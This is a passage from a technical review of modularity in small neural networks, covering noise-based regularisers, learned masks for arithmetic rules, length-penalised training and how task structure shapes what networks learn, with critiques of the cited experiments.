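| Linear, only one signal non-zero at a time | Poisson | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Linear | Multiplicative | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kept positive by a bias | Multiplicative | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| ReLU pairs, for positive and negative values | Multiplicative | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Mixing carries no penalty for linear neurons with multiplicative noise. This fits a control experiment in which Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to copy its four inputs. Its weights were dense, with no blocks. They conclude that the nonlinearity and the bias are probably essential, but the control also replaced the four random curves with $y_i=x_i$, so the difference could come partly from the task.

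Separate channels have the clearest advantage in the row with a bias. A neuron that must stay positive needs a bias large enough to offset its lowest input. If it carries one signal, that lowest value is $-1$. If it carries the scaled sum, both signals can reach their minimum together, so the lowest value is $-\sqrt2$ and the neuron needs a larger bias, which means more activity and noise. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* to prove that, under certain conditions, the least active representation gives each neuron at most one factor.

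The argument depends on the signals reaching their extremes together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that whether neurons separate or mix the signals depends roughly on how rectangular the signals' joint range is. If the two signals in the table filled a diamond instead of a square, they could never both be at their minimum, and the costs in the row with a bias would change to 2.33 for separate neurons and 1.33 for mixed ones. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks trained to report two properties of an image, where removing the corners of the joint range caused much more mixing than removing its diagonal. The inputs of Qian and colleagues fill a four-dimensional cube, which favours separate neurons.

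Instead of using a bias to keep its neurons positive, a ReLU network can use one neuron for a signal's positive values and another for its negative values. These pairs incur a quarter of the penalty of separate neurons with a bias, and the penalty is the same whether or not the pairs mix the signals. The proof excludes this option by assuming that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors. In a correction to one of their theorems, Whittington and colleagues state this assumption and other conditions explicitly, and note that the result does not hold without them.

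The random curves may be the reason the regression task favours separate channels. To bend $y_1$ at $x_1=0.5$, a network must keep the bend at $x_1=0.5$ for every value of $x_2$. A neuron that mixes the two inputs bends along a diagonal line instead, and other neurons then have to cancel the unwanted part. Mixing would therefore add activity and weight in any layer used for nonlinear computation. However, Whittington and colleagues found separate channels in deep ReLU networks even when the target was linear. They penalised activity and weights separately, so the results aren't directly comparable, but bends in the target are evidently not always necessary. Training ReLU networks on $y_i=x_i$ with multiplicative noise would show whether bends matter in the regression task.

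### Other penalties and nonlinearities

Qian and colleagues also tried standard regularisers and other nonlinearities on the separable task.

| Training condition | Connections after training |
|---|---|
| Weighted activity, leaky ReLU | Modular |
| Weighted activity, tanh or sigmoid | Less modular than with ReLU |
| Squared activity alone | Modular, with dead neurons |
| L2 | Mixed |
| L1 | Very sparse, with unstable eigenvalues |
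| Dropout of 5% of activities | Modular |

An unweighted penalty on activity can silence a neuron permanently. The weighted version avoids this because the penalty depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron with weak outgoing connections is barely penalised for being active, so it can become active again later.

The L1 result is inconclusive. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights makes the first step of the measure divide by zero, which is probably why the eigenvalues were unstable. L1 did produce compact sets of weights for each rule in the arithmetic tasks of Shi and colleagues, who tested for modules by silencing individual weights. L2's failure doesn't contradict the polynomial experiment, because the L2 networks there scored better than their shuffled copies without having cleanly separated blocks.

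Dropout works because it is a kind of multiplicative noise. It silences a neuron of activity $h$ with probability $p$, so the mean squared change in activity is $ph^2$. With $p=0.05$, this is five times the variance of multiplicative noise with $\sigma=0.1$. The extra loss from mixing under multiplicative noise may therefore help to explain, along with redundant neurons, why dropout made the image networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable.

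Qian and colleagues predicted that tanh and sigmoid would weaken the effect. Both flatten out for large inputs, so the activity and the penalty on it stop growing there. Tanh is also almost linear near zero, where it should behave like the linear networks that did not form modules. The tanh networks were slightly less modular than the sigmoid ones. A tanh network without blocks could still have modules in directions that combine several neurons, like those in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues. Qian and colleagues did not look for such modules.

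A linear network can form modules in a special case, which is Poisson noise with only one non-zero input at a time. Averaged over such examples, the added loss is proportional to

$$L_{12}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i [W_2]_{ij}^2\Big)\Big(\sum_k\big|[W_1]_{jk}\big|\Big).$$

For each hidden neuron $j$, this multiplies an L2 penalty on its outgoing weights by an L1 penalty on its incoming weights. The L1 part increases the penalty for drawing on several inputs, so the mixed solution's value in the table of costs is 0.71 instead of 0.50. A linear network with one hidden layer formed separate groups for its four inputs when trained this way. It also formed them with ordinary inputs and $L_{12}$ as the regulariser, but not with L1 or L2 alone. In deeper nonlinear networks, $L_{12}$ still produced modules but left some neurons dead.

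### Tasks that require some mixing

Fully separate channels can't solve a task that combines two of its inputs, so Qian and colleagues tested where a network with the weighted-activity regulariser does the combining. They used a matrix $R$ that rotates the second and third values by 45 degrees, turning a pair $(a,b)$ into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$. In the early-mixing task, the rotation comes before the nonlinear functions. In the late-mixing task, it comes after them:

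$$y_{\text{early}}=f(Rx),\qquad y_{\text{late}}=Rf(x).$$

Each network has three hidden layers and therefore four layers of weights. In the late-mixing task, the first three weight layers each had four blocks, and only the last combined the middle two channels. In the early-mixing task, the first weight layer combined the middle two inputs, and the later layers each had four blocks. In both networks, the regulariser confined the mixing to the one layer where the formula requires it.

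Qian and colleagues count three modules in the first layer of the early-mixing network, but it may have four. The second and third channels of this task carry the scaled sum and difference of $x_2$ and $x_3$. A neuron that carries the sum has two positive weights of equal size, and a neuron that carries the difference has two weights of equal size and opposite signs. The measure discards the signs, so it would put both kinds of neuron in one module even if no neuron mixed the two channels. The four separate blocks in the next layer suggest this happened, because they could not easily keep the channels apart if the first layer had mixed them.

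Whittington and colleagues found a similar division between layers. Their networks received mixtures of six independent factors, and with penalties on activity and weights, every layer separated the factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs but kept the same targets, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. They suggest that the early layers first had to undo the cubing.

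### How much data the channels need

The blocks appear only when the network has enough training examples. Qian and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of inputs $D$, widening the hidden layers in proportion, and measured the gap after the $D$-th eigenvalue. For each $D$, the gap followed an S-shaped curve as they increased the number of distinct examples $N$. They took the midpoint of that curve, $N^*$, as the number of examples needed for modules, and found that it grew roughly exponentially with $D$.

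They explain this growth with a counting argument. To discover that $y_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, a learner that considers every possible function has to estimate the slope of $y_1$ in each direction. It can do so from about $D$ examples that lie close enough together for the function to be nearly straight between them. Curvature makes the estimates less accurate, so it needs $\beta D$ examples for some $\beta$ greater than 1. Suppose "close enough" means inside a small cube with sides of length $\Delta$, and the inputs fill a cube with sides of length $\ell$. A random example falls in the small cube with probability $(\Delta/\ell)^D$, so the learner needs

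$$N^*\approx\beta D\left(\frac{\ell}{\Delta}\right)^D.$$

If $\ell/\Delta=10$ and we ignore $\beta$, this gives 40,000 examples for four inputs and 100 billion for ten.

However, a procedure that takes much less work can find the same structure. Given 200 random examples with ten inputs and ten outputs, we can sort them by $x_1$. If $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, its values will trace a smooth curve, as long as the function doesn't oscillate too quickly. If we sort by any other input, the values of $y_1$ will jump around. Repeating this for all 100 pairs of inputs and outputs reveals the ten channels without new examples or advance knowledge of which input belongs to which output.

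Sorting needs so few examples because it assumes that each output depends on only one input. It can't rule out that $y_1$ also depends on $x_2$ in some small region that none of the 200 examples reached. The counting argument applies to a learner that doesn't make this assumption. Qian and colleagues note that a learner that knew the modular structure would need only about as many examples as a task with one input requires. The exponential growth they measured is therefore a property of these networks and this regulariser, and the task doesn't require it. Longer training may also explain part of the effect, if networks with more examples received more weight updates.

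### Benefits of modules that emerged

Qian and colleagues tested whether the networks that formed modules during training were resistant to noise. In a modular network, $y_1$ depends on $x_1$ alone. In a mixed network, the other inputs also reach $y_1$ through several paths whose effects cancel, and noise disturbs the cancellation. They trained networks without noise, using either weighted-activity or L2 regularisation, then added multiplicative noise during testing. Given enough training data, the weighted-activity networks had lower errors than the L2 networks, and this advantage appeared at about the same amount of data as the modules did.

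The timing suggests that the modules helped, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. The regulariser estimates the damage from multiplicative noise, so a network trained to minimise it should resist that noise even without modules. A fairer comparison would need modular and mixed networks with equally low values of the regulariser.

### Benefits of modules that were built in

The evidence on generalisation comes from different networks, in which Qian and colleagues fixed the modules in advance. The task has two inputs and one output,

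$$f(x_1,x_2)=\chi\big[\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)\big],$$

where $\chi$, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ each take a single number. The modular network processes the inputs in two disconnected blocks and then combines the results in later layers. They compared it with a fully connected network and with a bottleneck network, which has the same narrow middle but a fully connected first layer. All three had only ordinary weight decay as a regulariser.

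In one experiment the target was a bell-shaped function,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=e^{-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)},$$

on the disc with radius 1. They trained the networks on the two quadrants where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and tested them on the other two. The modular network's error was about equally low on both halves of the disc, while the other two networks did much worse on the half they had not seen. The outputs of the two blocks were quadratic functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, up to scaling and a constant. Modular networks also generalised best when the component functions were random sine waves and the training data came from random patches of the input space.

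In the bell-shaped task, the training data cover every value of $x_1$ and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1, and the test set is new only in how it combines them. The experiment therefore shows that the modular network can recombine familiar inputs, but not that it can handle values outside the training range.

A network with the right modules can still learn the wrong functions. In two or three of 20 runs, the modular network found a solution that fitted the training data but failed on the other half of the disc. In a simple version of this solution, each block outputs $x^2$ for positive inputs and $-x^2$ for negative ones, and the later layers use the absolute value of the sum. This gives the correct answer when both inputs have the same sign, but the squares partly cancel when the signs differ. At $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=-0.5$ they cancel completely, so the network predicts 1 where the correct value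 is 0.37. When Qian and colleagues varied the share of the disc used for training, they discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the errors before averaging, which removes most of these failures from the results.

Built-in blocks may not fully compute the functions assigned to them either, because later layers could do some of the computation instead. To test this, Qian and colleagues returned to the task with four functions and put blocks of varying depth before three fully connected hidden layers. If a block does all the nonlinear computation for its function, its output should be a linear function of the target. The later layers often did part of the computation when blocks had only one layer, but blocks with two or more layers computed most of the functions themselves.

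Those blocks were completely disconnected from one another, which may be important. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* found experimentally that structural modules do not generally guarantee functional specialisation unless the separation between them is extreme.

Qian and colleagues did not test whether modules that emerge during training let a network recombine inputs as the built-in modules did. Emergent modules may not easily do so, because a network needs many examples to form them, and the advantage of the built-in modules was that they worked with examples from only part of the input space. A network could instead form its modules on one task with plenty of data and then learn a new task from limited data. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given brains a similar head start, but they did not run this experiment.

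## Tasks whose outputs share sums, products and squares

A network that learns four unrelated curves gains nothing by using one part for two of them, but outputs that overlap can share a computation. If one output is $ab$ and another is $a^2+ab$, the network can compute $ab$ once and send it to both outputs, or compute it twice. As with shared monomials, removing a shared part damages every output that uses it, so a test based on finding a separate part for each output would favour the network that computes $ab$ twice.

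Sharing a result is also different from sharing an operation. The outputs $ab$ and $a^2+ab$ both use the product $ab$, whereas $a^2$ and $b^2$ apply the same operation to different numbers. An MLP can share only results, because it uses each weight once per example and a group of neurons that is squaring $a$ can't also square $b$ in the same pass. The accuracy baselines, chance levels and worked examples below are this reference's own calculations.

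### Learned masks for addition and multiplication

Csordás and colleagues asked whether networks use different weights for different functions, and the same weights for a function they perform more than once. Their on/off switches work as follows. Each weight in the frozen network gets an adjustable number $l_i$, and the switch keeps the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. The network runs with randomly sampled switches while gradient descent adjusts the $l_i$ to minimise

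$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i.$$

The first term is the error on one chosen function, such as addition. The second pushes every switch towards off. Gradients can't pass through a hard switch, so the method approximates them with those of a smooth one. At the end, the mask contains every weight whose switch has a probability above 0.5 of being on. Each switch must be either on or off, because a mask that rescaled weights could build a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

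If the strength $\alpha$ is too low, unneeded weights stay in the masks and separate modules look shared. Csordás and colleagues set $\alpha$ by training a mask on the whole task, raising $\alpha$ until accuracy starts to drop, and then lowering it slightly.

In their test of specialisation, a network receives two numbers and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them modulo 100. Both operations use the same input and output neurons. The masks for the two operations overlapped heavily in the first and last layers and less in the hidden layers. The size of the overlap is hard to interpret because multiplication needed about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would make up 26% of the weights that appear in at least one mask.

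Csordás and colleagues therefore rely more on accuracy after removing weights. An inverted mask removes exactly the weights that a function needs and keeps the rest. The results for the feedforward network were:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask only | 100% | 0% |
| All except the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication mask only | 1% | 100% |
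| All except the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

With only the addition weights, the network adds even when the signal specifies multiplication. Removing those weights leaves multiplication partly working, but removing the weights in the multiplication mask, which is larger, breaks both operations. The weights are somewhat specialised, but much less than they would be if the network had two separate modules.

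### Why the double addition was not shared

The double-addition task from the first section tests whether a network reuses an operation. Since an MLP can't use the same weights for both sums at once, Csordás and colleagues presented one pair of numbers at a time and set the other pair to zero. The network could then use the same hidden weights for both sums, but the masks for the two sums had few weights in common.

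The method can detect sharing when it exists. When the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair over to the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the pairs, the masks overlapped almost completely. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether two operations are alike. They suggest this is because reuse requires routing. The network has to bring both pairs to the same adder in the same format, then send each answer to a different place. Ordinary weights transform data as they move it, which makes such routes hard to learn.

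The hidden layers were less cleanly divided than the accuracies in the first section suggest. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and kept the input and output weights that the full task needs, accuracy fell to 7% or 8% on the targeted sum and to about 62% on the other. When they left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy on both sums stayed near 90%. The network had apparently learned more than one way to compute each sum, and so more than two copies of addition in total.

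Spare capacity seems to encourage such duplication. In a series of image tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, a network shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones.

Learned masks can also find structure that training did not produce. *Break It Down* (2023), a study of subnetworks in language and vision models, trained masks on a randomly initialised language model. Some of the resulting subnetworks still did better on the sub-task they were trained for than on another one. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only the early or only the late layers. They reasoned that a mask that had created a new computation would not fit the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except their large feedforward network on double addition, and a smaller version of that network behaved like the others.

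### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Shi and colleagues train one MLP with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to compute five functions of two input numbers at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The fifth equals $a^2+ab$, so the network could compute it from two of the other outputs.

The inputs $a$ and $b$ are seven-bit binary numbers from 0 to 127. Each answer keeps only its last seven bits, so the arithmetic is modulo 128. For $a=12$ and $b=11$, the five answers are 23, 4, 16, 121 and 20. The network has 14 inputs and 35 outputs, one per bit, and is trained to minimise the mean squared error between its outputs and the correct bits. For scoring, an output above 0.5 counts as a one, and accuracy is the share of correct bits.

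This task is a discrete analogue of polynomial regression. The formulas are polynomials, but the network has to learn to carry digits instead of approximating a smooth curve, and a mistake in the bit worth 64 counts no more than a mistake in the bit worth 1.

Scoring by bits also gives a fairly high score to a network that ignores its input and always outputs the same answer. The best constant answer gets 50% of the bits right for $a+b$ and 57% for $ab$ or $a(a+b)$. It gets 69% for the squares, partly because the second-lowest bit of a square is always zero.

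To find the weights that matter to each rule, Shi and colleagues set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn. The score of weight $q$ for rule $r$ is the average squared change in that rule's seven outputs:

$$S_{r,q}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_r(x)-f_r^{(-q)}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Within each weight matrix, a rule's mask keeps the weights whose scores for that rule are at or above the 75th percentile and exceed a tiny minimum. The mask holds about a quarter of the weights when effects are widely spread, but far fewer when L1 has made most weights irrelevant. In one set of 120 networks, the smallest mask for $a(a+b)$ kept about 1.1% of the weights, or 2,200.

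The retention test then deletes everything outside a rule's mask, apart from the biases, and measures accuracy on all five rules relative to the full network. Across 30 networks, keeping only one rule's mask preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and reduced accuracy on the others. The same pattern appeared with logical rules, with pictures of digits in place of binary numbers, and in a small transformer.

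### Specialisation by layer

Shi and colleagues also score how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. They divide a weight's scores by the average squared size of each rule's output, set the score to zero for any rule whose mask excludes the weight, and convert the five numbers into shares $p_r$ that sum to 1. The weight's concentration is

$$z_q=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\frac{1}{5}}{1-\frac{1}{5}}.$$

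For each weight, $z_q$ is 1 if only one rule depends on the weight, 0.375 if two rules depend on it equally, and 0 if all five depend on it equally. The specialisation score $M$ averages $z_q$ over a layer's weights, counting important weights more.

After 5,000 epochs without regularisation, the median $M$ was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three successive blocks of hidden-layer weights, so specialisation did not increase steadily with depth. At L1 strength 1, it was 0.440 in the second block and 0.481 in the third. At strength 5, the third block reached 0.883, which is the score of a weight with 95% of its importance on one rule and 5% on another. Doubling the strength to 10 gave 0.874. (These strengths follow the paper's figures, which multiply the values used in training by five.)

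The specialisation took time to develop. At strength 5, the third block's median was 0.516 after 1,000 epochs. The first block stayed comparatively unspecialised, and the second levelled off at intermediate values.

The penalty averages the absolute weights within each matrix, so it penalises each of the 4,200 weights in the first block about 21 times as heavily as a weight in the later blocks. This makes the first block hard to compare with the others, but the second and third blocks each have 90,000 weights and the same penalty per weight.

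Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers keep features that several rules need, while later layers work with features that are easier to separate. Specialisation in the last block may have a simpler cause. L1 also removes output weights, so a neuron in the last hidden layer may end up connected to the bits of only one rule. Every weight into that neuron then counts as specialised, whatever the neuron computes.

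The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. At strength 5, a penalty on $|w|^{0.5}$ worked much like L1. Both produced stronger specialisation in the deeper blocks and small masks that preserved their rules. L2 produced larger masks that preserved their rules less well, and $M$ was lower in the deeper blocks.

### Whether the masks favour specialised parts

The design of the retention test guarantees part of its result. A weight into another rule's output has no effect on the addition outputs, so its score for addition is exactly zero and the addition mask deletes it. With only the addition mask applied, the other 28 outputs receive only their biases and give the same answer for every input. Accuracy on the other rules would therefore fall to that of a constant answer even if all five rules shared every hidden neuron.

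The published figures are close to what constant answers would produce. In a small benchmark, the full networks got 76% of bits right, and single-rule masks retained 95% of that accuracy on their own rules. The best constant answers would retain about 79% on average, 16 percentage points less. In a separate experiment with different training settings, Shi and colleagues report differences of roughly 16 to 19 points in the two conditions with the clearest selectivity. A fairer test would mask only the hidden layers and keep all the output weights, much as Csordás and colleagues did for double addition.

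The specialisation score avoids this problem by treating each hidden block separately, but it is sensitive to mask size. If five masks each contained a random quarter of a block's weights, all equally important, about 52% of the selected weights would belong to only one mask, and $M$ would be 0.51. If each mask contained a random 5%, $M$ would be 0.88, because small random sets rarely overlap.

The unregularised networks scored well below 0.51, so their rules share important weights more than random masks of that size would. The procedure therefore does not find specialisation everywhere. The high scores under strong L1 are harder to judge, because smaller masks overlap less by chance, but drawing them from fewer surviving weights increases the overlap. The relevant baseline would randomly reassign the surviving weights to rules while keeping the size of each mask, but Shi and colleagues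 report no such control. The comparison between L1 and L2 has the same weakness, since L2 produced larger masks.

Another limitation is that the masks were chosen and tested on the same held-out examples. This is probably a minor problem, because the masks come from a fixed rule, not a search for high accuracy.

### Rebuilding one rule from the others

Shi and colleagues then used the extracted parts to compute $a(a+b)$ in two new ways. Each part is a copy of the trained network with everything outside one rule's mask set to zero. The sequential route runs the addition part on $a$ and $b$, rounds its seven outputs to zeros and ones, and feeds the result to the multiplication part together with $a$. The parallel route runs the squaring and multiplication parts on the original inputs, rounds both answers, and feeds them to the addition part. For $a=12$ and $b=11$, the sequential route computes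 $23\times12=276$, which is 20 modulo 128, and the parallel route computes $16+4=20$.

Neither route involved retraining. Both recovered much of the full network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$ at all four L1 strengths, and the sequential route was slightly better on average. At strengths 5 and 10, both routes matched or exceeded the full network. They could exceed it because the full network had not always learned the fifth rule well; in the worst case, it got 78% of the bits right.

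The sequential route is a demanding test of the multiplication part. The training set covered only 2,500 of the 16,384 possible pairs, so most of the pairs $(a+b,\,a)$ were new to the network. The multiplication part must have learned something more general than a table of answers.

But the success does not depend on compact modules, because the routes also worked in networks trained without regularisation, whose parts were large and diffuse. Any network that can add and multiply can be run twice to compute $a(a+b)$, even without masks, so a useful control would chain the complete network in the same way. The experiment also does not show whether the trained network itself uses its product $ab$ when it computes the fifth output. A researcher could test this by removing the hidden weights that compute $ab$ and checking whether the network also gets $a(a+b)$ wrong.

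Another experiment hints indirectly at shared computation. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the loss on $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ by five, average accuracy improved on all five rules. Doing the same for either square raised accuracy on that square but lowered it on the other rules on average, and doing so for addition lowered accuracy even on addition. Shared computation could explain the first result. However, these networks were trained at a learning rate 500 times as high as in the comparison of L1 strengths, so some of the changes may reflect unstable training.

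### Direct evidence of reuse

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) includes a removal test on two tasks. Both need the remainder of $a$ after division by the same number, and each also needs a remainder that the other does not. Removing the weights that compute the shared remainder for either task destroyed performance on both, so the network had evidently computed that remainder once and used the result for both tasks.

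*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) looked for reuse in a target closer to the polynomial tasks. Networks that learn modular addition often represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. When one network was trained on addition, multiplication and $x^2+y^2$ with shared layers, its computation of $x^2+y^2$ had the characteristic frequency of its addition circuit. That frequency was absent from a network trained on $x^2+y^2$ alone. The match suggests partial reuse, although a shared frequency is weaker evidence than showing that removing part of the network damages both tasks.

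Transformers can also reuse one operation across different forms of a problem. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small transformer used the same addition circuit whether the numbers appeared as constants or as variables. In larger language models, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a compact set of neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B used one base-10 addition mechanism for both ordinary sums and questions about months and weekdays.

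These findings are compatible with the results on double addition, because a transformer has some of the routing that an MLP lacks. It applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, and its attention layers can move information between positions. Csordás and colleagues doubted that attention would be enough to produce reuse, but the later results are more encouraging.

### Charging connections for their length

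A penalty can also encourage an MLP to share results in a way that is visible in its wiring. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which charges more for long connections than for short ones. They place the neurons of each layer along a line from 0 to $A$ and stack the layers at a vertical distance $y_*$. A connection between neurons at positions $x_j$ and $x_k$ in neighbouring layers has length

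$$d_{jk}=|x_j-x_k|+y_*,$$

and the training loss becomes

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\Big(\sum d_{jk}|w_{jk}|+\sum y_*|b_j|\Big).$$

With $A=0$, every connection has the same length and the penalty is ordinary L1. For the formulas below, $A=2$ and $y_*=0.1$, so a weight between neurons at opposite ends of two layers is penalized 21 times as much as an equal weight between neurons where one is directly above the other.

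Gradient descent can get stuck with useful neurons in the wrong places. Every 200 steps, the method therefore picks the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another in its layer if this shortens the connections. A swap moves a neuron with its weights, so the network's function does not change. Inputs and outputs can move too, so the researcher does not decide in advance which inputs belong together.

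Liu and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of formula, with inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1:

| Outputs | Structure in the trained network | Loss without the method | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$ | Two parallel modules, one for each output | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$ | A layer with three active neurons, one for each square | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
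| $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$ | A layer with one active neuron, which closely tracks the sum under the root | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |

The middle row is the clearest case of a shared result in polynomial regression. A network with a separate part for each output would have to compute six squares, but this one computes three and sends $x_1^2$ to all three outputs. Its loss is almost eight times as high as without the method, though still about 0.05% of the average variance of the labels. The neurons could also have carried mixtures of the squares, but the extra connections would have increased the penalty.

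The nonlinearity probably helped too. These networks use SiLU, $\sigma(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Liu and colleagues found that a single such neuron plus a straight line comes close to a square:

$$x^2\approx-1.33x+1.84\,\sigma(1.53x).$$

A ReLU network needs a group of neurons to do the same, so its modules would be harder to see in a diagram.

Another task has the outputs $x_1x_4+x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4-x_2x_3$. Both outputs need both products, so no module could serve only one output. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. The full method gave two parallel modules, and its test loss was slightly higher than that of unpenalised training but lower than that of L1. The length penalty without swaps left some long connections.

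The penalty directly rewards short connections, so a tidy diagram is partly a result of the method. The grouping of the inputs is more informative, because the training data alone determine which inputs must be combined. Liu and colleagues mostly judge the modules by eye, from diagrams in which weak connections are too thin to see. Noise-driven training, by contrast, can produce separate channels without a layout.

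Visible modules do not always have separate functions either. On addition modulo 59, the method produced a network with three tree-like modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the modules seem to contribute parts of a single answer. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters in a majority, but a majority vote among three should still work with one voter removed. Changing the initial weights by about one millionth also altered the wiring of the later layers considerably, although the tree-like pattern remained.

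Later work added measurements to the diagrams. The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* reports that the method gave the highest modularity score on every test problem, as computed by Newman's method for graphs. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extended length-based penalties to reinforcement learning and added ways to extract the modules and identify their functions. *Growing Brains* applied the method to recurrent networks trained on a set of compositional tasks. Neurons with similar functions also ended up close together and connected to one another, and the networks balanced performance and sparsity better than those trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty.

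## Which features of the task change the structure learned

The designer of a synthetic task decides how its monomials overlap, how many inputs and outputs it has, and whether one formula covers every input. Few studies have varied one of these choices and then looked for modules. Most measured how quickly or accurately a network learns, which can change while its internal structure stays the same. The table lists the evidence for ordinary MLPs, those without built-in modules.

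| Feature of the task | Effect on structure | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Monomials that build on one another | Not measured | Much faster when most inputs are irrelevant |
| Several outputs from the same input | Shared neurons, proved for one input and one hidden layer | Changes which curve the network draws between data points |
| A mixture of two kinds of picture | Inconclusive | Little change in accuracy without dropout |
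| A different relevant input in each cluster of examples | Many specialised neurons | Better accuracy than methods that learn one set of features |
| More rules to choose between | Not measured | Larger disadvantage against an ideal modular network |
| More inputs | Separate channels need more examples | Accurate predictions need more examples |

The small worked examples below are this reference's own calculations.

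### Monomials that build on one another

A polynomial can contain the building blocks of its own higher terms, as $x+xy$ does, or it can contain a high term alone. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets that show the difference:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

The network receives $d$ inputs $z$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and must learn that only three of them matter. It has one hidden layer and trains on each example only once, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch. Abbe and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn $h_2$ but not $h_1$, although both depend on the same three inputs.

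The difference comes from how the network finds the relevant inputs. The term $z_1$ correlates directly with the first input, so training soon strengthens the weights from that input. Once some neurons respond to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ gives them a signal about $z_2$, and $z_1z_2z_3$ then gives them one about $z_3$. With $z_1z_2z_3$ alone, the network has to find all three inputs at once, starting with almost no signal about any of them.

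Fast learning requires that the monomials can be put in an order where each adds at most one new input. For example, $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ meets this condition because its first four terms introduce the inputs one at a time, but $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ does not, because $z_3z_4$ adds two inputs at once. The condition is also sufficient, except for rare choices of coefficients.

A follow-up by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measures how far a target falls short of this condition. Its leap is the largest number of new inputs that any monomial adds when the monomials are in the best order, so $h_2$ has leap 1 and $h_1$ has leap 3. They conjecture that a target with leap $L$ takes about

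$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of 100 steps for $h_2$ and 10,000 for $h_1$. They prove a version of this for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using one hidden layer and a modified form of SGD. In a simulation with 100 inputs, they trained a network on $z_1+z_1\cdots z_5+z_1\cdots z_9+z_1\cdots z_{14}$. The error fell in steps as the network picked up one monomial after another, with long plateaus in between.

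Neither paper looks for modules, but the mechanism suggests that neurons that have learned to use $z_1$ may go on to use $z_2$ and $z_3$, so that the three monomials share neurons. If so, a staircase would speed up learning and make the monomials harder to remove separately. A removal test could check this, but the effect may be weak in the 512-polynomial task because it has only two inputs, both relevant, which leaves little to search for.

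### Several outputs from the same input

The number of outputs has a better-established effect on structure. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) study networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, $T$ outputs, and a direct linear connection from the input to the outputs. They ask which of the networks that fit $N$ training points exactly have the smallest sum of squared weights. An L2 penalty favours these networks.

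Since rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change its function, they can set every incoming weight to size 1. The penalty then becomes

$$\sum_k\sqrt{v_{k1}^2+\dots+v_{kT}^2},$$

where $v_{kt}$ is the weight from neuron $k$ to output $t$. Suppose two outputs both need a bend at the same value of the input, one of size 3 and the other of size 4. A single neuron that serves both costs $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, while two separate neurons cost $3+4=7$. The penalty therefore rewards sharing even if the outputs have nothing else in common.

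Nakhleh and colleagues prove that joining the training points with straight lines always gives the smallest penalty. With two or more outputs, this solution is almost always the only one. A network can produce it with $N-1$ neurons, all of which contribute to every output. In a demonstration, three single-output networks fitted the same five points with three different curves. When the networks had a second output with random labels, all three fitted the points with straight lines between them.

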